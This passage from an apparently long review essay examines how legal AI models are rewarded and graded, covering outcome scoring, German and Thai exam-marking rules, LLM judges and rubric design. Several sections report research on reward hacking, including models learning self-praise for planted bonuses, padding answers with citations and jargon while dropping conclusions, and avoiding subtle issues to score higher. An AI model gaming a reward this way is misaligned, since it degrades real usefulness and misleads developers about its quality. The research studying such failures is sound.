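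After training on the full score, the model resolved more issues correctly but raised fewer of them, even though the scheme gives points for raising an issue and deducts none for getting it wrong. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the way issues build on each other: a mistake on a smaller issue does more damage to the conclusions above it than leaving the issue out. The model could therefore score higher by avoiding subtle issues. A client may need a lawyer most for those issues, since one of them may defeat the obvious conclusion. When the researchers instead gave the untrained model relevant statutes and precedents to read, its coverage, correctness and final orders all improved.

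### Where outcome scoring works

None of this makes outcome scoring useless. Its best defence begins with the fact that a developer trains on thousands of rulings, so individual errors matter less than they do in a single case. Suppose that a share ε of the recorded answers to yes-or-no questions are wrong at random. A model that is truly right with probability a will match the recorded answer with probability

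$$a(1-\varepsilon) + (1-a)\varepsilon = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)a$$

If 10 per cent of the records are wrong, a model that is right 80 per cent of the time scores 74 per cent, and one that is right 70 per cent of the time scores 66 per cent. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 8, but the better model still scores higher. In the same way, a model trained on the rulings of every asylum judge in Miami would not simply copy the harshest judge.

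This argument holds only if the errors are random and there is a right answer for them to obscure. If most judges in a court share a prejudice, training on more of their rulings will teach the prejudice more thoroughly. If a question has two defensible answers, averaging gives the more popular one, as in the example of the 100 judges, even though the other isn't a mistake.

The defence is stronger where such questions are rare. In the human rights cases that Xu and colleagues collected, judges split on only about 7 per cent of the complaints under particular articles, and in most of the split chamber votes only one judge dissented. Most of these complaints, then, plausibly had one clear answer. Outcome scoring also suits exam questions with carefully chosen facts and routine questions such as whether a deadline has passed. Developers should still compare the score with that of a program that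 always gives the most common answer.

Outcome rewards can also improve reasoning indirectly. Kang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 grade the reasoning in 500 cases without telling it what structure to expect. The model trained by imitation scored 3.14 out of 5, compared with 3.36 for the model with an added outcome reward and 3.90 for the model with their full reward. Lee and colleagues found that responses with better marks on the issues were more likely to get the final order right. That correlation comes partly from the scoring method, because the issue marks measure agreement with the court's steps towards its order. Still, both results suggest that matching the outcome and arguing well often go together, though neither guarantees the other.

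Another advantage of a correctness term is that it gives a model an incentive to commit to a conclusion. *Better Call Reward* (2026) shows that if a reward depends only on surface features of legal writing, a model can score just as well without ever reaching one.

Finally, predicting courts is useful in itself. If the builder and the owner in the earlier example had both trusted the same accurate forecast, they could have settled and saved the cost of a trial. The court's decision is the right thing to score such a forecast against, because the forecast is about what the court will do. The forecast should be a probability, and the developer should test it on what the parties knew before the ruling, not on facts taken from the judgment.

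### Reversed rulings and assigned sides

Even a forecast of a ruling must specify the court and the date. A collection of judgments could contain both the lower courts' ruling that Elmer Palmer inherits and the ruling by New York's highest court that he does not. Training on the lower courts' rulings would discourage good arguments for the testator's daughters. Removing every reversed ruling would not fully solve this, because a reversed ruling can still be the right answer to how a particular court would decide. The First Circuit's ruling on the dredge *Super Scoop* is an example.

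A developer can handle many such cases by making the question more precise. "Would the First Circuit have treated this dredge as a vessel in 2000?" and "Is it a vessel under federal law today?" have different recorded answers, and a model can learn both. To write such questions, the developer needs a record of each case's later history, including new legislation and decisions that overrule it.

Advocacy is harder, because the client's interests determine which side the advocate takes. Suppose a developer asks a model to argue for the ambulance driver in a case that the driver lost. If all eight of the model's answers follow the instruction, they conclude "not liable" and get zero reward because none matches the ruling. The model therefore learns nothing about which defence was best. If one answer concedes liability instead, it becomes the only match and gets an advantage of +2.65, while the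 seven answers that defend the driver get −0.38 each.

Training only on the winning side avoids rewarding such a betrayal, but then all eight answers match and the rewards again contain no information. An excellent argument can also lose, as Judge Gray's did in *Riggs*. To teach advocacy, a developer needs to compare two arguments for the same side, and a record of who won is not enough to do that.

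## Can graders credit several defensible answers?

Law examiners often have to mark well-argued answers that reach opposite conclusions, and some countries regulate how they do it. Their main tool is the rubric, a list of criteria with points or levels. Developers of legal AI increasingly give rubrics to an LLM judge, a language model that grades the answers of people or other models.

### The German right to a defensible answer

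German lawyers must pass state examinations, so a bad mark can keep people out of an occupation the constitution leaves them free to choose. In two decisions of 17 April 1991, the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that candidates have answer latitude (*Antwortspielraum*). As Nagl explains in his review, an examiner must not mark a solution as wrong if it is defensible and the candidate has argued for it consistently and with weighty reasons. One decision concerned multiple-choice exams, where the answer key usually allows only one option.

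This latitude means that an examiner may not mark a defensible answer wrong, but he may give a candidate who argues for it weakly fewer points than someone who argues well for the same view or its opposite. The courts make a similar distinction. They fully review whether an examiner treated a defensible answer as wrong, but they leave judgments about its persuasiveness and structure to him unless he misread the script, applied unequal standards, contradicted himself or considered something improper.

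German law also forbids examiners to count an error twice. A candidate might wrongly say that the emergency exception to the park rule protects only ambulance crews, and conclude that a doctor who drove in to save a life is liable. The conclusion is wrong only because of the earlier mistake, so it is a follow-on error (*Folgefehler*). The examiner may deduct points for misreading the exception, but must then judge the later steps on the candidate's own premise. If the candidate also overlooks a sentence in the facts saying that the council gave the doctor permission, that is a new mistake and loses further points. The examiner decides how heavily to weigh the original mistake.

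An examiner can follow these rules without deciding whether Dworkin or Hart was right about hard cases. She has to decide whether an argument is good enough, and lawyers can often agree on that even when they disagree about the conclusion.

### Eight tiers in Thailand

The Thai Bar Council has written the relation between result and reasoning into its marking regulation. Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, translate its eight tiers, which score an answer out of 10:

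| Reasoning | Result matches the official answer | Result differs |
|---|---|---|
| Unusable | 0–1 | 0 |
| Somewhat acceptable | 2–5 | 1–2 |
| Acceptable | 5–6 | no tier |
| Good | 7–8 | 2–4 |
| Very good | 9–10 | no tier |

Under the regulation, a candidate who reaches the wrong result by good reasoning earns 2 to 4 points, while one who reaches the right result by unusable reasoning earns at most 1. An outcome reward would rank them in the opposite order because it would credit lucky guesses.

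It gives much less credit to a candidate who defends another view. The scoring clause allows at most 4 points for a result that differs from the official answer, even if the result is defensible and well argued, and a pass requires roughly half marks. If a question contains several issues, the examiner applies the tiers to each one separately, so the cap affects only the disputed issue. A German examiner who capped a defensible answer because of its result would probably violate the candidate's answer latitude.

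The cap matters more when the official answer comes from a court. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) has LLMs grade AI models' answers to 1,670 items on the Thai tiers, using Thai court decisions as the official answers. The best of 33 models scored 7.78 out of 10. Under the tiers, a model that makes a strong case for the losing side can get at most 4 points on that item, even if several judges would have agreed with it.

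A grader who credits alternative answers still has to mark down those based on the wrong law. In one item, a woman died without any of the heirs named in the social security statute, and her sister claimed the lump sum. A court rejected the claim in 2014, but Parliament added siblings to the list in 2015, so a model that reads today's statute will award the sister the money. That answer may be well reasoned, but it applies the wrong law, and no competent lawyer would defend it. Thirteen models scored 0.45 points lower on average when they read the current text of a rule that had changed since the decision than when they read the text in force at the time.

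### A lawful path that skips a step

A rubric can unintentionally reject defensible answers. Suppose an exam question describes a visitor who rides a scooter into the park to help someone who has collapsed. The examiner expects candidates to find that the scooter is a vehicle (step A, 4 points) and then to ask whether the emergency exception applies (step B, 6 points).

One candidate argues that the by-law covers only vehicles that endanger passers-by, and that this scooter is not one of them. If her argument is defensible, the rider needs no exception and step B does not arise. She earns 3 of the 4 points for step A. Another candidate treats the scooter as a vehicle and earns 3 points for step A and 3 for step B.

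| How the examiner calculates the total | Candidate who stops at step A | Candidate who does both steps |
|---|---|---|
| Out of 10 for everyone | 3/10 = 30% | 6/10 = 60% |
| Out of the steps the candidate needed | 3/4 = 75% | 6/10 = 60% |

If the answer is marked out of 10, a candidate who takes the short path would earn only 40 per cent even for a perfect treatment of step A, so she would fail for taking a view that the law allows. If the total is rescaled to 4, the same candidate would instead get full marks without showing that she could handle an exception.

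Nagl, who works through the same problem with these weights, suggests adding steps to the rubric for the other path. The examiner should weight them so that equally good performances earn equal marks, whatever their length. In the scooter case, she could reserve the remaining six points for testing the narrow reading against the by-law's wording and purpose, and for answering the best objections to it. There is no formula for deciding which performances are equally good, so the examiner has to judge this and apply the same standard to everyone.

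She can also ask for an auxiliary opinion (*Hilfsgutachten*), in which candidates say what would follow if their answer to step A were wrong. Everyone then has to discuss the exception, so she can again mark everyone out of 10. But this is fair only if the question tells candidates to do it.

Some disputes are easier to mark because the choice between two views changes the result but not the steps needed to reach it. The rubric can then give points for stating the requirement, applying it to the facts and weighing the arguments, whichever side the candidate takes. LEGIT's issue trees, by contrast, give points for reaching the court's conclusion on each issue. Such a rubric is more detailed than a single recorded answer, but it still records only one court's reasoning.

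Marking becomes even harder when a candidate denies step A for a bad reason. Her answer also lacks step B, so a grader who sees only that gap cannot tell her answer from the defensible one. The rubric therefore has to record why a step is absent. Nagl would have graders distinguish four cases: the candidate failed to meet the criterion, the criterion did not apply, the grader is uncertain about it, or the grading system failed to check it. He also warns that when an answer contradicts itself, the grader must not pick whichever path scores better. A candidate contradicts herself, for example, if she says that the scooter is not a vehicle and later relies on the ban on vehicles.

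All this takes time. PLawBench, a Chinese benchmark of practical legal tasks, took about three hours of expert time per item, including the rubric. No examiner can list every sound argument in advance, so Nagl would send unexpected paths to a human examiner. He also considers reserving up to a tenth of the points for qualities such as an unforeseen but sound solution, as long as the examiner gives a written reason for awarding them. In the scooter example, that would restore at most one of the six points out of ten that the candidate stands to lose.

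### Three examiners, 26 models and a missing citation

Experiments can test whether LLM judges can apply such standards. Akarajaradwong and colleagues had 42 people preparing for the Thai bar and eight AI models answer the same three questions on partnership and company law. Three examiners trained by the Bar Council, called A, B and C, had written the questions and official answers. They marked the scripts without knowing that any came from a machine. All three examiners and 26 models then marked the same 15 answers, which came from five of the participants. Each grader had the question, the regulation, the official answer and the candidate's answer.

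The examiners agreed fairly well on two of the questions, with a Krippendorff's alpha of .75, but on the remaining question they agreed less than chance would produce, with an alpha of −.34. That question concerned a company that had replaced its directors and registered the change, which the government had not yet published in the Royal Gazette. Two of the old directors bought 20 refrigerators in the company's name and kept them. The seller could demand payment from the company, because section 1023/1 of the Thai Civil and Commercial Code protects outsiders who deal with a company in good faith.

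Three candidates gave the right result but, according to Akarajaradwong and colleagues, did not name section 1023/1. The examiners and the three models that the researchers studied most closely scored them as follows:

| Answer | A | B | C | Claude 4.6 Opus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5.5 | 7 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |

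Examiner A considered the candidates' reasoning unusable because it left out the decisive section. Examiners B and C thought the reasoning was good because it included the idea of good faith, even without the section number. The regulation does not specify how serious such an omission is, so both ways of marking are defensible.

Most of the models graded more like B and C than like A. Twenty-two of the 26 gave these answers an average of at least 5, which the researchers count as in or near the majority's range of 6 to 8. Three averaged between 4.5 and 4.9. Only GPT-5.4 Nano, a small OpenAI model, came near A, with an average of 2.3, but it gave one of the three answers 5.5, so no model consistently marked as A did. The pattern held for large and small models from many companies.

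All three examiners accepted the candidates' results but disagreed about the importance of a citation, so their disagreement is not evidence about whether the models would credit a different legal result. A's comment that the second candidate had reached the right conclusion by a wrong route makes the distinction between the result and the support for it slightly less clear. But nobody gave the graders a well-argued answer with the opposite conclusion to mark.

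The study reveals a problem with how developers choose judges, which is often to pick the model that agrees best with a panel of human graders. If two of the three humans share a reading, a model that follows the third will look inaccurate and the developer will discard it. The three models in the table agreed with one another at an alpha of .77 across the 15 answers, compared with .36 for the examiners. The models agreed more closely partly because none of them held A's view, so their higher alpha doesn't necessarily mean they graded better. Sharing an official answer also raised their agreement. When the researchers withheld it, the models' alpha fell to .47.

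Averages can hide the disagreement too. The examiners' average for the first answer is 5.3, a score that none of them gave and that matches neither way of marking. The three models gave it 5.5, 6 and 5.5, so a developer who compared these scores with the average would think the models had done very well.

Equal scores can hide opposite views of the law. Examiner B and two of the models gave 4 points to an answer about partnership debts. The researchers infer from B's comments that he thought the candidate's result was wrong but the reasoning was good. The models thought the result was right and the reasoning only somewhat acceptable. Checking whether a judge recognises alternative results therefore requires the tier it chose as well as its score.

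A rubric that rewards reasoning also does not guarantee that the judge will grade the reasoning. GPT-5.4 Mini gave the three disputed answers 7.5 or 8 points each. It regularly commented that a candidate's reasoning was wrong or incomplete but still placed the answer in the "good reasoning" tier because the final result was right, in effect using the Thai tiers to score outcomes.

These findings come from 15 answers, and the main dispute comes from three answers to one question. With a different third examiner, A's reading might have been the majority view. The findings do not show that models always prefer the lenient reading, and the agreement of 22 models does not prove that the other reading is mistaken.

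### Answers that depart from the model solution

In *BenGER*, Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark with 596 exam-style cases and 531 shorter questions on German law. For each exam-style case, they gave an LLM judge the facts, a reference solution and the answer to be marked. As German examination law would suggest, they prompted the judge to give comparable points to defensible alternatives that fitted the facts and were soundly argued, and not to punish an error twice.

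The judge marked ten aspects of each answer for a total of 100 points, of which 20 were for correct results. Mistaking a defensible alternative for an error could change whether an answer passes. Suppose an answer deserves 60 points, including all 20 for a defensible result that differs from the reference solution. Under the benchmark's conversion table, that is a grade of 7 on the German scale, a pass. If the judge treats the result as an error and gives it only 8 points, the total falls to 48 and the grade to 3, a fail.

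To check the judge, GPT-5.4-mini, Nagl and colleagues had three reviewers mark each of 45 solutions without knowing who or what had written them. People wrote 15 without AI and 15 with its help, and models wrote the other 15. On the 30 human-written solutions, the judge's marks had a correlation of .76 with the reviewers' average marks and differed from them by 10.8 points out of 100 on average. The reviewers also disagreed a lot with each other, and their highest and lowest marks for a solution were 23.9 points apart on average.

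Nagl and colleagues report that the remaining disagreement between judge and reviewers mainly concerned presentation and results that an answer reached by a different path from the reference solution. They do not give separate figures for those alternative paths, so the size of the problem is unknown. But the finding suggests that telling a judge to respect alternatives is not enough to make it do so reliably.

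The judge also marked solutions by AI models less accurately, which benchmarks mainly exist to score. Its marks for these solutions had a correlation of .64 with the reviewers' average, and the correlation for the correctness of results fell from .76 to .62. In a test of whether the judge could replace a human reviewer, it passed against three of the five reviewers on human-written solutions, but against none on the models' solutions. These results are very uncertain because there were so few solutions and reviewers.

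The judge's trouble with answers that take a different path from the reference solution is unlikely to come from a preference for similar wording. Compared with the human reviewers, the judge gave relatively low marks to answers that shared many words with the reference. This is not conclusive, because a judge that avoids very high and very low marks would produce the same pattern if good answers tend to share more words with the reference. The judge may detect that an answer takes another path but misjudge whether that path is sound, which is a harder problem to fix.

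### A judge that accepted too much

A grader can also credit too many answers. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) tested three AI models on the qualifying exam for members of Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes about public contracts. In the written part, candidates have two hours to decide a case and draft the ruling. The models worked under time limits, and the researchers did not correct their drafts. The official examining committee marked the rulings. GPT-4o also marked them, using criteria the researchers had taken from the committee's documents.

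The committee failed all three rulings for cardinal errors, which are mistakes serious enough to fail a script on their own, and gave them 8 to 37 points out of 100. According to Nagl, the LLM judge gave them 85 to 90, even though it had both the criteria and the correct legal analysis.

Fluent writing cannot fully explain these marks. Karp and colleagues set eight criteria. The use of legal provisions and the analysis of the facts were worth 30 points each, and structure, language and style made up the other 40. A ruling with 85 points must therefore have earned at least 45 of the 60 points for law and facts, so the judge either missed the decisive errors or treated them as minor.

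The rubric's additive scoring may have contributed. In a defeasible argument, one undercutting defeater can destroy the support for the conclusion, however well the author handled everything else. A ruling that overlooks a decisive exception can still earn points on an additive rubric for citing real statutes, describing the facts accurately and having a clear structure. Strecker and colleagues recommend that each marking scheme define in advance which errors override the total. Nobody has tested whether such a rule would have corrected the judge in the Polish exam, and examiners disagree about which errors should override the total.

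GPT-4o is also far weaker than current models, and there were only three rulings, so the gap of at least 48 points is weak evidence of what a new judge would do. But a judge that gives almost everything 85 points will give defensible alternatives 85 points too. High marks for alternatives are therefore evidence of good grading only if the same judge gives low marks to answers that no competent lawyer would defend.

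### Rubrics or comparisons

Someone who doubts that a rubric can foresee every good answer might use pairwise comparison instead, which doesn't require anyone to write down in advance what a good answer contains. A grader reads two answers and picks the better one, and many such choices produce a ranking.

JudgmentBench, an experiment that Nagl reviews, provided strong support for this method. AI models wrote answers to 30 tasks from commercial legal practice at three intended levels of quality. Practising attorneys then graded the answers, either by comparing pairs or by applying rubrics that other attorneys had written. The table gives the rank correlation between the grades and the intended levels, where 1 means the graders recovered the order perfectly and 0 means their grades had no relation to it.

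| Grader | Comparing pairs | Applying a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Attorneys | .91 | .15 |
| GPT-5.4, measured against the attorneys' orderings | .38 | .20 |

The attorneys knew the law and had detailed criteria, yet their rubric scores hardly reflected the answers' order of quality. Experienced lawyers seem to find it easier to recognise a better answer than to break its quality down into points.

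However, JudgmentBench created its quality levels by changing the instructions to the model, so the better answers were better in every respect. Real answers rarely differ this way. One may spot an issue that another misses but handle the main question less well. Rubrics exist to deal with such trade-offs, but few arose in JudgmentBench. The researchers also did not check the rubrics beforehand against answers of known quality, so the attorneys may have used poor ones.

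Other experiments are more favourable to rubrics. In a study of German exams, GPT-5's marks agreed much more closely with those of human graders when it had both a sample solution and a marking scheme. Its weighted kappa, another measure on which 1 is perfect agreement, rose from .31 to .60 in criminal law and from .58 to .91 in public law. The same additions reduced GPT-5.1's agreement with the graders, so the benefit depends on the model. In a study of 205 scripts from four American law school exams, GPT-5's marks correlated with the professor's at .78 to .93 when it used the professor's rubric and at .66 to .80 without it. Having it compare pairs of scripts using the rubric brought no further improvement.

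None of these experiments tested how answers with different conclusions fare in comparisons. In principle, comparison has the advantage that equally well-argued answers for "liable" and "not liable" should each win about half the time and rank equally, even if the examiner had thought of only one of them. But this works only if graders ignore which side they agree with. Suppose 60 of 100 lawyers favour "liable" and all 100 pick the answer they agree with. "Liable" then wins 60 per cent of the comparisons although its argument is no better, and the ranking reflects the majority's view of the law. A developer can avoid this by comparing two answers for the same side, which also suits advocacy, but then doesn't learn from the comparison whether the other side is defensible.

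Nagl's main objection to comparison is that a bare preference gives no reasons. A student who learns that her script ranked fortieth does not know what was missing and cannot show that the examiner overlooked her argument. Her rank also depends on the quality of the other scripts. German candidates are entitled to the essential reasons for their grade, so bare comparison would not be enough for their exams. The objection is weaker for ranking AI models, which have no right to an explanation, although their developers would still want one. The objection also applies only to comparisons without reasons. A grader could compare two answers criterion by criterion and explain each choice, but Nagl found no test of that method on legal answers.

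### How to test a grader on alternatives

Nagl searched the English and German research literature up to 12 October 2026, though not exhaustively, and found no automatic grader of legal answers that anyone had tested on defensible alternatives or follow-on errors. He is not a neutral observer, since he develops rubric judges and helped build BenGER, but the gap he reports does not make his own approach look better.

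BenGER comes closest to testing this. Its judge had the right instructions, and the reviewers could notice when it went wrong on unusual answers. But real answers differ in many ways at once, so a low mark could be due to an unexpected conclusion, a weak argument or poor structure.

Nagl proposes to isolate the cause by taking one real answer and changing a single thing about it. The examiner decides beforehand how much each change may affect the mark. For the scooter case, a simple version could use four answers of similar length and style:

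| Answer | Mark it should receive |
|---|---|
| "Liable", with a sound argument from the by-law's wording | High |
| "Not liable", with an equally sound argument from its purpose | About the same |
| "Not liable", with the decisive reason removed | Clearly lower |
| "Not liable", because scooters are animals | Very low |

A grader that looks for a recorded answer of "liable" will mark the second answer too low. One that resembles the judge in the Polish exam may mark the first two correctly but also give the others high marks. Only a grader that responds to the quality of the argument will mark all four correctly. A similar test can cover follow-on errors. The tester changes an early step and adapts the later ones to match, and the grader should deduct only what the examiner allows for the early step. If the tester then adds a new mistake later in the answer, the grader should still find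 it.

Someone also has to establish that the first two answers are equally sound. A single expert is not enough, since examiner A and examiner B could both be competent and disagree by six points. The tester can ask several lawyers to mark the answers independently, and accept any mark that one of them can justify to the others. For the disputed Thai answers, that might mean accepting 1 or 2 as well as 6 to 8, but not 4. Accepting several marks can also change which judge looks best. In one study that Nagl cites, judges performed up to 31 per cent worse when researchers had selected them by forcing graders to give a single label.

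Even a grader that passes its test will meet arguments the test didn't include. German law requires a human examiner to read every exam script personally, and that examiner can recognise a good argument the rubric left out and reconsider the mark if the candidate objects. Benchmarks and training runs usually involve too many answers for anyone to do this. Sending only the doubtful answers to a person would help, but there may be many of them. In a calculus exam, where answers are much easier to check than in law, human graders had to mark about 70 per cent of the items before the combined system was as accurate as they were.

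## What do models learn from rubrics and other substitute rewards?

A grader that makes few mistakes on a benchmark can still be a poor guide for training. When a developer uses the grader only to measure a model, its mistakes do not change how the model answers. In training, if the grader gives too much credit for some habit, the model produces more answers with that habit, and the grader makes the same mistake more often.

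Even a tiny grading error can affect training. Suppose a model writes eight equally good answers about the scooter, and the grader gives seven of them 0.60 but gives the eighth 0.61 for opening with a Latin maxim. An error of 0.01 would hardly matter on a benchmark, but GRPO divides each answer's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation, which is also tiny here. The answer with the maxim therefore gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as if the grader had given it 0.90. Differences in quality usually hide such a small bonus, but over thousands of questions those differences average out and the bonus remains.

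In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted biases in the reward used to train a small model on general instructions and medical questions. The reward was an LLM judge's score, plus a 0.5 bonus whenever the answer had a chosen feature, such as certain words or self-praise. In six of eight runs the model learned to earn the bonus, and its reward kept rising while the score without the bonus fell or levelled off. On a medical benchmark, the model scored 42.8 before this training, 47.4 after training without a planted bias, and 36.1 after training with the bonus for self-praise.

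The models found a bias sooner when the feature already tended to appear in good answers. This is a particular worry for law, where good answers usually cite authorities and use technical terms.

### Rewarding the look of a legal answer

In *Better Call Reward*, Subramanyam Sahoo and Justin Shenk trained the model Qwen3-8B to produce the outward signs of legal writing. The reward was

$$r = 1.0\,C + 0.7\,J + 0.3\,W$$

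where C stands for the number of citations, J for the number of legal jargon terms and W for the number of words. They measured each in standard deviations from the untrained model's average, up to a limit of three. Whether the answer was correct made no difference to the reward.

The questions were yes-or-no tasks from LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tests, and included whether a piece of evidence is hearsay. The instructions told the model to finish with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No". Sahoo and Shenk then tested it on 320 questions that it had not seen in training:

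| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, out of all questions | .500 | .072 |
| Gave an answer in the required format | .900 | .109 |
| Correct, out of the answers in that format | .556 | .657 |
| Citations per response | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Jargon terms per response | 0.09 | 1.08 |
| Words per response | 107 | 193 |

Accuracy collapsed to .072 because the model mostly stopped giving answers that the test could count. After training, only about 35 of its answers (.109 of the total) could be counted, and .657 of those were right. That share was .556 before training, but the rise is weak evidence that the model could still reason as well as before, because it rests on so few answers. On a smaller set of questions, only one of five countable answers was right.

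The token limit may have cut off the missing answers. The model could write at most 256 tokens in training and in the test, but the reward kept rising with length up to about 308 words, more than 256 tokens can hold. Responses averaged 250 tokens in the second half of training, and the answer had to come last. Alternatively, the model may have learned to avoid committing to an answer. Under either explanation, it raised its reward by becoming less useful. Testing the trained model with a higher limit would distinguish between the two, but Sahoo and Shenk have not yet done so. The cut-off may well account for most of the drop, because the model gains only room for more words by leaving out an answer.

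This was one training run of one model, and the reward was based only on citations, jargon and length, which no careful examiner would rely on alone. But it suggests a risk for developers who want to be fair to several defensible answers. If they remove the conclusion from the reward so that "liable" and "not liable" can score equally, they also remove the incentive to reach a conclusion. One remedy Sahoo and Shenk suggest is a penalty for giving no answer, which would treat both conclusions alike.

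Adding a reward for the correct answer would also help, but only if it were large. By their estimate, a bare "Answer: Yes" earned about −1.1 from the surface features, while the long responses late in training averaged about 1.0. A correct one-line answer would therefore outscore a typical long response only if the reward for correctness were more than about 2.

### Grader errors and gaps in the rubric

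A serious rubric can fail because the grader misapplies it or because it leaves something out. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated these causes in medicine and science. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model against rubrics, using either a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three leading models not used in the training then graded the same answers on the same rubrics.

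To measure grader error, they took the criteria that the training grader had just begun to credit and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected. With the weak grader, this share rose during training from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. With the stronger grader, it stayed between 15 and 28 per cent, with no upward trend. The stronger grader therefore removed much of the error, but not all of it.

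Both graders made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, implied something it should have stated, or was merely on the right topic. In a legal rubric, a criterion might require an answer to state the emergency exception and explain why it applies. A grader that made these mistakes would give full credit to an answer that only mentions emergencies, and training would make such answers more common.

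Mahmoud and colleagues looked for gaps in the rubric by having the panel compare the original model with the medical model trained by the stronger grader. The panel chose the trained model on 85.8 per cent of the questions when it used the rubric, but chose the original model on 78.4 per cent when it did not. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher than the original's for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

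The likely explanation is that 90.2 per cent of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Only 8.6 per cent depended on whether the answer's claims were true or whether it avoided something undesirable. The model added more of what the rubrics listed, and its answers became longer and contained more false claims. A stronger grader could not prevent this, because it was applying the rubrics correctly and they gave little weight to those faults. It did reduce the fall in overall quality, which in medicine was 0.95 points with the stronger grader and 2.26 with the weaker one.

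This evidence is limited because the panel consisted of models, which may share blind spots, and because Mahmoud and colleagues trained each version once and did not test whether different weights would have prevented the decline. But the same thing could happen in law. A rubric for the ambulance case might give points for mentioning the ban, the exception, the burden of proof and the purpose of the by-law. An answer could mention all four but misstate the exception in a way that undermines its conclusion.

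*Rubric Dropout* (2026) left out a random part of each rubric at every training step so that the model could not keep adapting to the same list. The model's scores from a stronger grader on new questions rose by up to 3 per cent on a medical benchmark and 7 per cent on a research benchmark. But this method cannot add criteria that were missing from the original rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a way to repair defects in rubrics before training starts.

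### When partial credit is not enough

The method that made rubrics popular as rewards comes from Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*. For each question, a language model reads a reference answer and writes 7 to 20 criteria, labelled essential, important, optional or pitfall. The reward can be the weighted share of criteria that a response meets:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

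Here c_j is 1 if the response meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and w_j is the criterion's weight. If the only criterion is that the response matches the recorded answer, this is an ordinary outcome reward. The grader can instead read the whole rubric and give a single mark from 1 to 10, which worked better in their experiments.

On a medical benchmark, a model trained this way scored 35.9 per cent, compared with 32.0 when the rubrics were written without the reference answer. Training with marks from a grader that had only a reference answer gave 31.7 per cent, and using a grader with neither a rubric nor a reference answer gave 23.9. However, GPT-4o-mini graded the responses both in training and in the main medical evaluation, and Mahmoud and colleagues later found it very easy to exploit, so some of the gain may not be real. A smaller improvement on multiple-choice science questions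 is more reliable, because it hardly depends on a grader's judgement.

The company Scale AI, where Gunjal and colleagues developed the method, also tried it on law, training a small model on 51 cases and testing it on 41. The model's score rose from 71.8 to 79.5. The much larger GPT-4.1 scored 76.9, a difference of about one case from the trained model. In one tax case, a firm that counted shops' stock argued its work was exempt as "electronic data processing". The rubric gave points for recognising that the court had ruled against the firm and for explaining that the true object of the service was counting stock. A lawyer who argued well for the firm would lose points on both criteria.

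She would still earn some credit for using the right statute and covering the facts. That might be enough to pass an exam, but in training it may make no difference. Suppose a rubric for the scooter case has an essential criterion worth 1.0 for concluding "liable", two important ones worth 0.7 each and an optional one worth 0.3. A response that concludes "not liable" but meets every other criterion gets 1.7/2.7, or 63 per cent. If the other seven responses in its group get full marks, its advantage is −2.65, the same as if it had scored zero. A well-argued minority answer can beat its group's average when the others argue badly, but the model becomes less likely to produce it as the others improve.

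### Steps and searches that lead to the court's result

A developer can grade the reasoning steps towards an answer instead of the whole answer. In *LegalReasoner*, Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) did this with 58,130 Hong Kong cases. They scored each step for correctness, for how far it advanced the argument, and for its "potential", which is the share of sampled continuations that end in the court's decision. The step's score is the lowest of the three, so one example step with 0.8 for correctness, 0.7 for progress and 0.33 for potential gets 0.33. They used these scores to train a model that checks each step while another model is answering. If a step scores below 0.5, the system tries to identify the type of error and correct it.

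Taking the lowest score makes sense because, as in the weakest-link principle for comparing arguments, a strong feature cannot make up for a fatal weakness. But this method leaves almost no room for a minority answer. If the court fined the scooter rider, a sound argument that the ban covers only dangerous vehicles will lead most continuations to "not liable", so its potential, and therefore its score, will be close to zero. The scores for correctness and progress also come from comparisons with the court's reasoning and judgment.

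The system agreed with the court in 80.3 per cent of the Hong Kong test cases, and in 74.5 per cent without the checking and correcting. A model fine-tuned only to predict judgments agreed in 72.4 per cent. The test favoured agreement, because Shi and colleagues had used the court's reasoning and judgment to expand the facts so that they would support the court's decision.

*LegalEvolver* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses rubrics to score the searches a model makes while working on a Chinese criminal case. In the paper's example, a man borrows someone's phone and runs off with it. The choice between fraud and theft depends on whether the victim meant to hand over the property, so a good search includes that question. A search for "elements of the crime of fraud" is not much use. The reward adds together scores for the searches, for format, and for matching the court's statute, charge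 and prison term.

The rubrics come from the model's own attempts. Another model compares pairs of attempts at the same case, where one matched the court more closely than the other, and proposes criteria that might explain the difference. Yang and colleagues keep the criteria that also identify the better searches in other pairs, and rebuild the rubrics after each round of training. The model scored an average of 61.5 across two collections of cases, compared with 59.9 when trained without the search rubrics. When the rubrics stayed the same throughout training, the gains shrank in later rounds.

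This reward relies on the court both in scoring the result and in choosing the criteria. A model that ends with a minority view can still earn points for good searches but loses those for the result. The rubrics do encourage the model to consider rival charges before settling on one. When three LLM judges rated the searches on whether they covered competing interpretations, Yang and colleagues' model came first. Considering several interpretations is useful in an adviser, even if the training rewards only one of them.

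### Scoring without a reference answer

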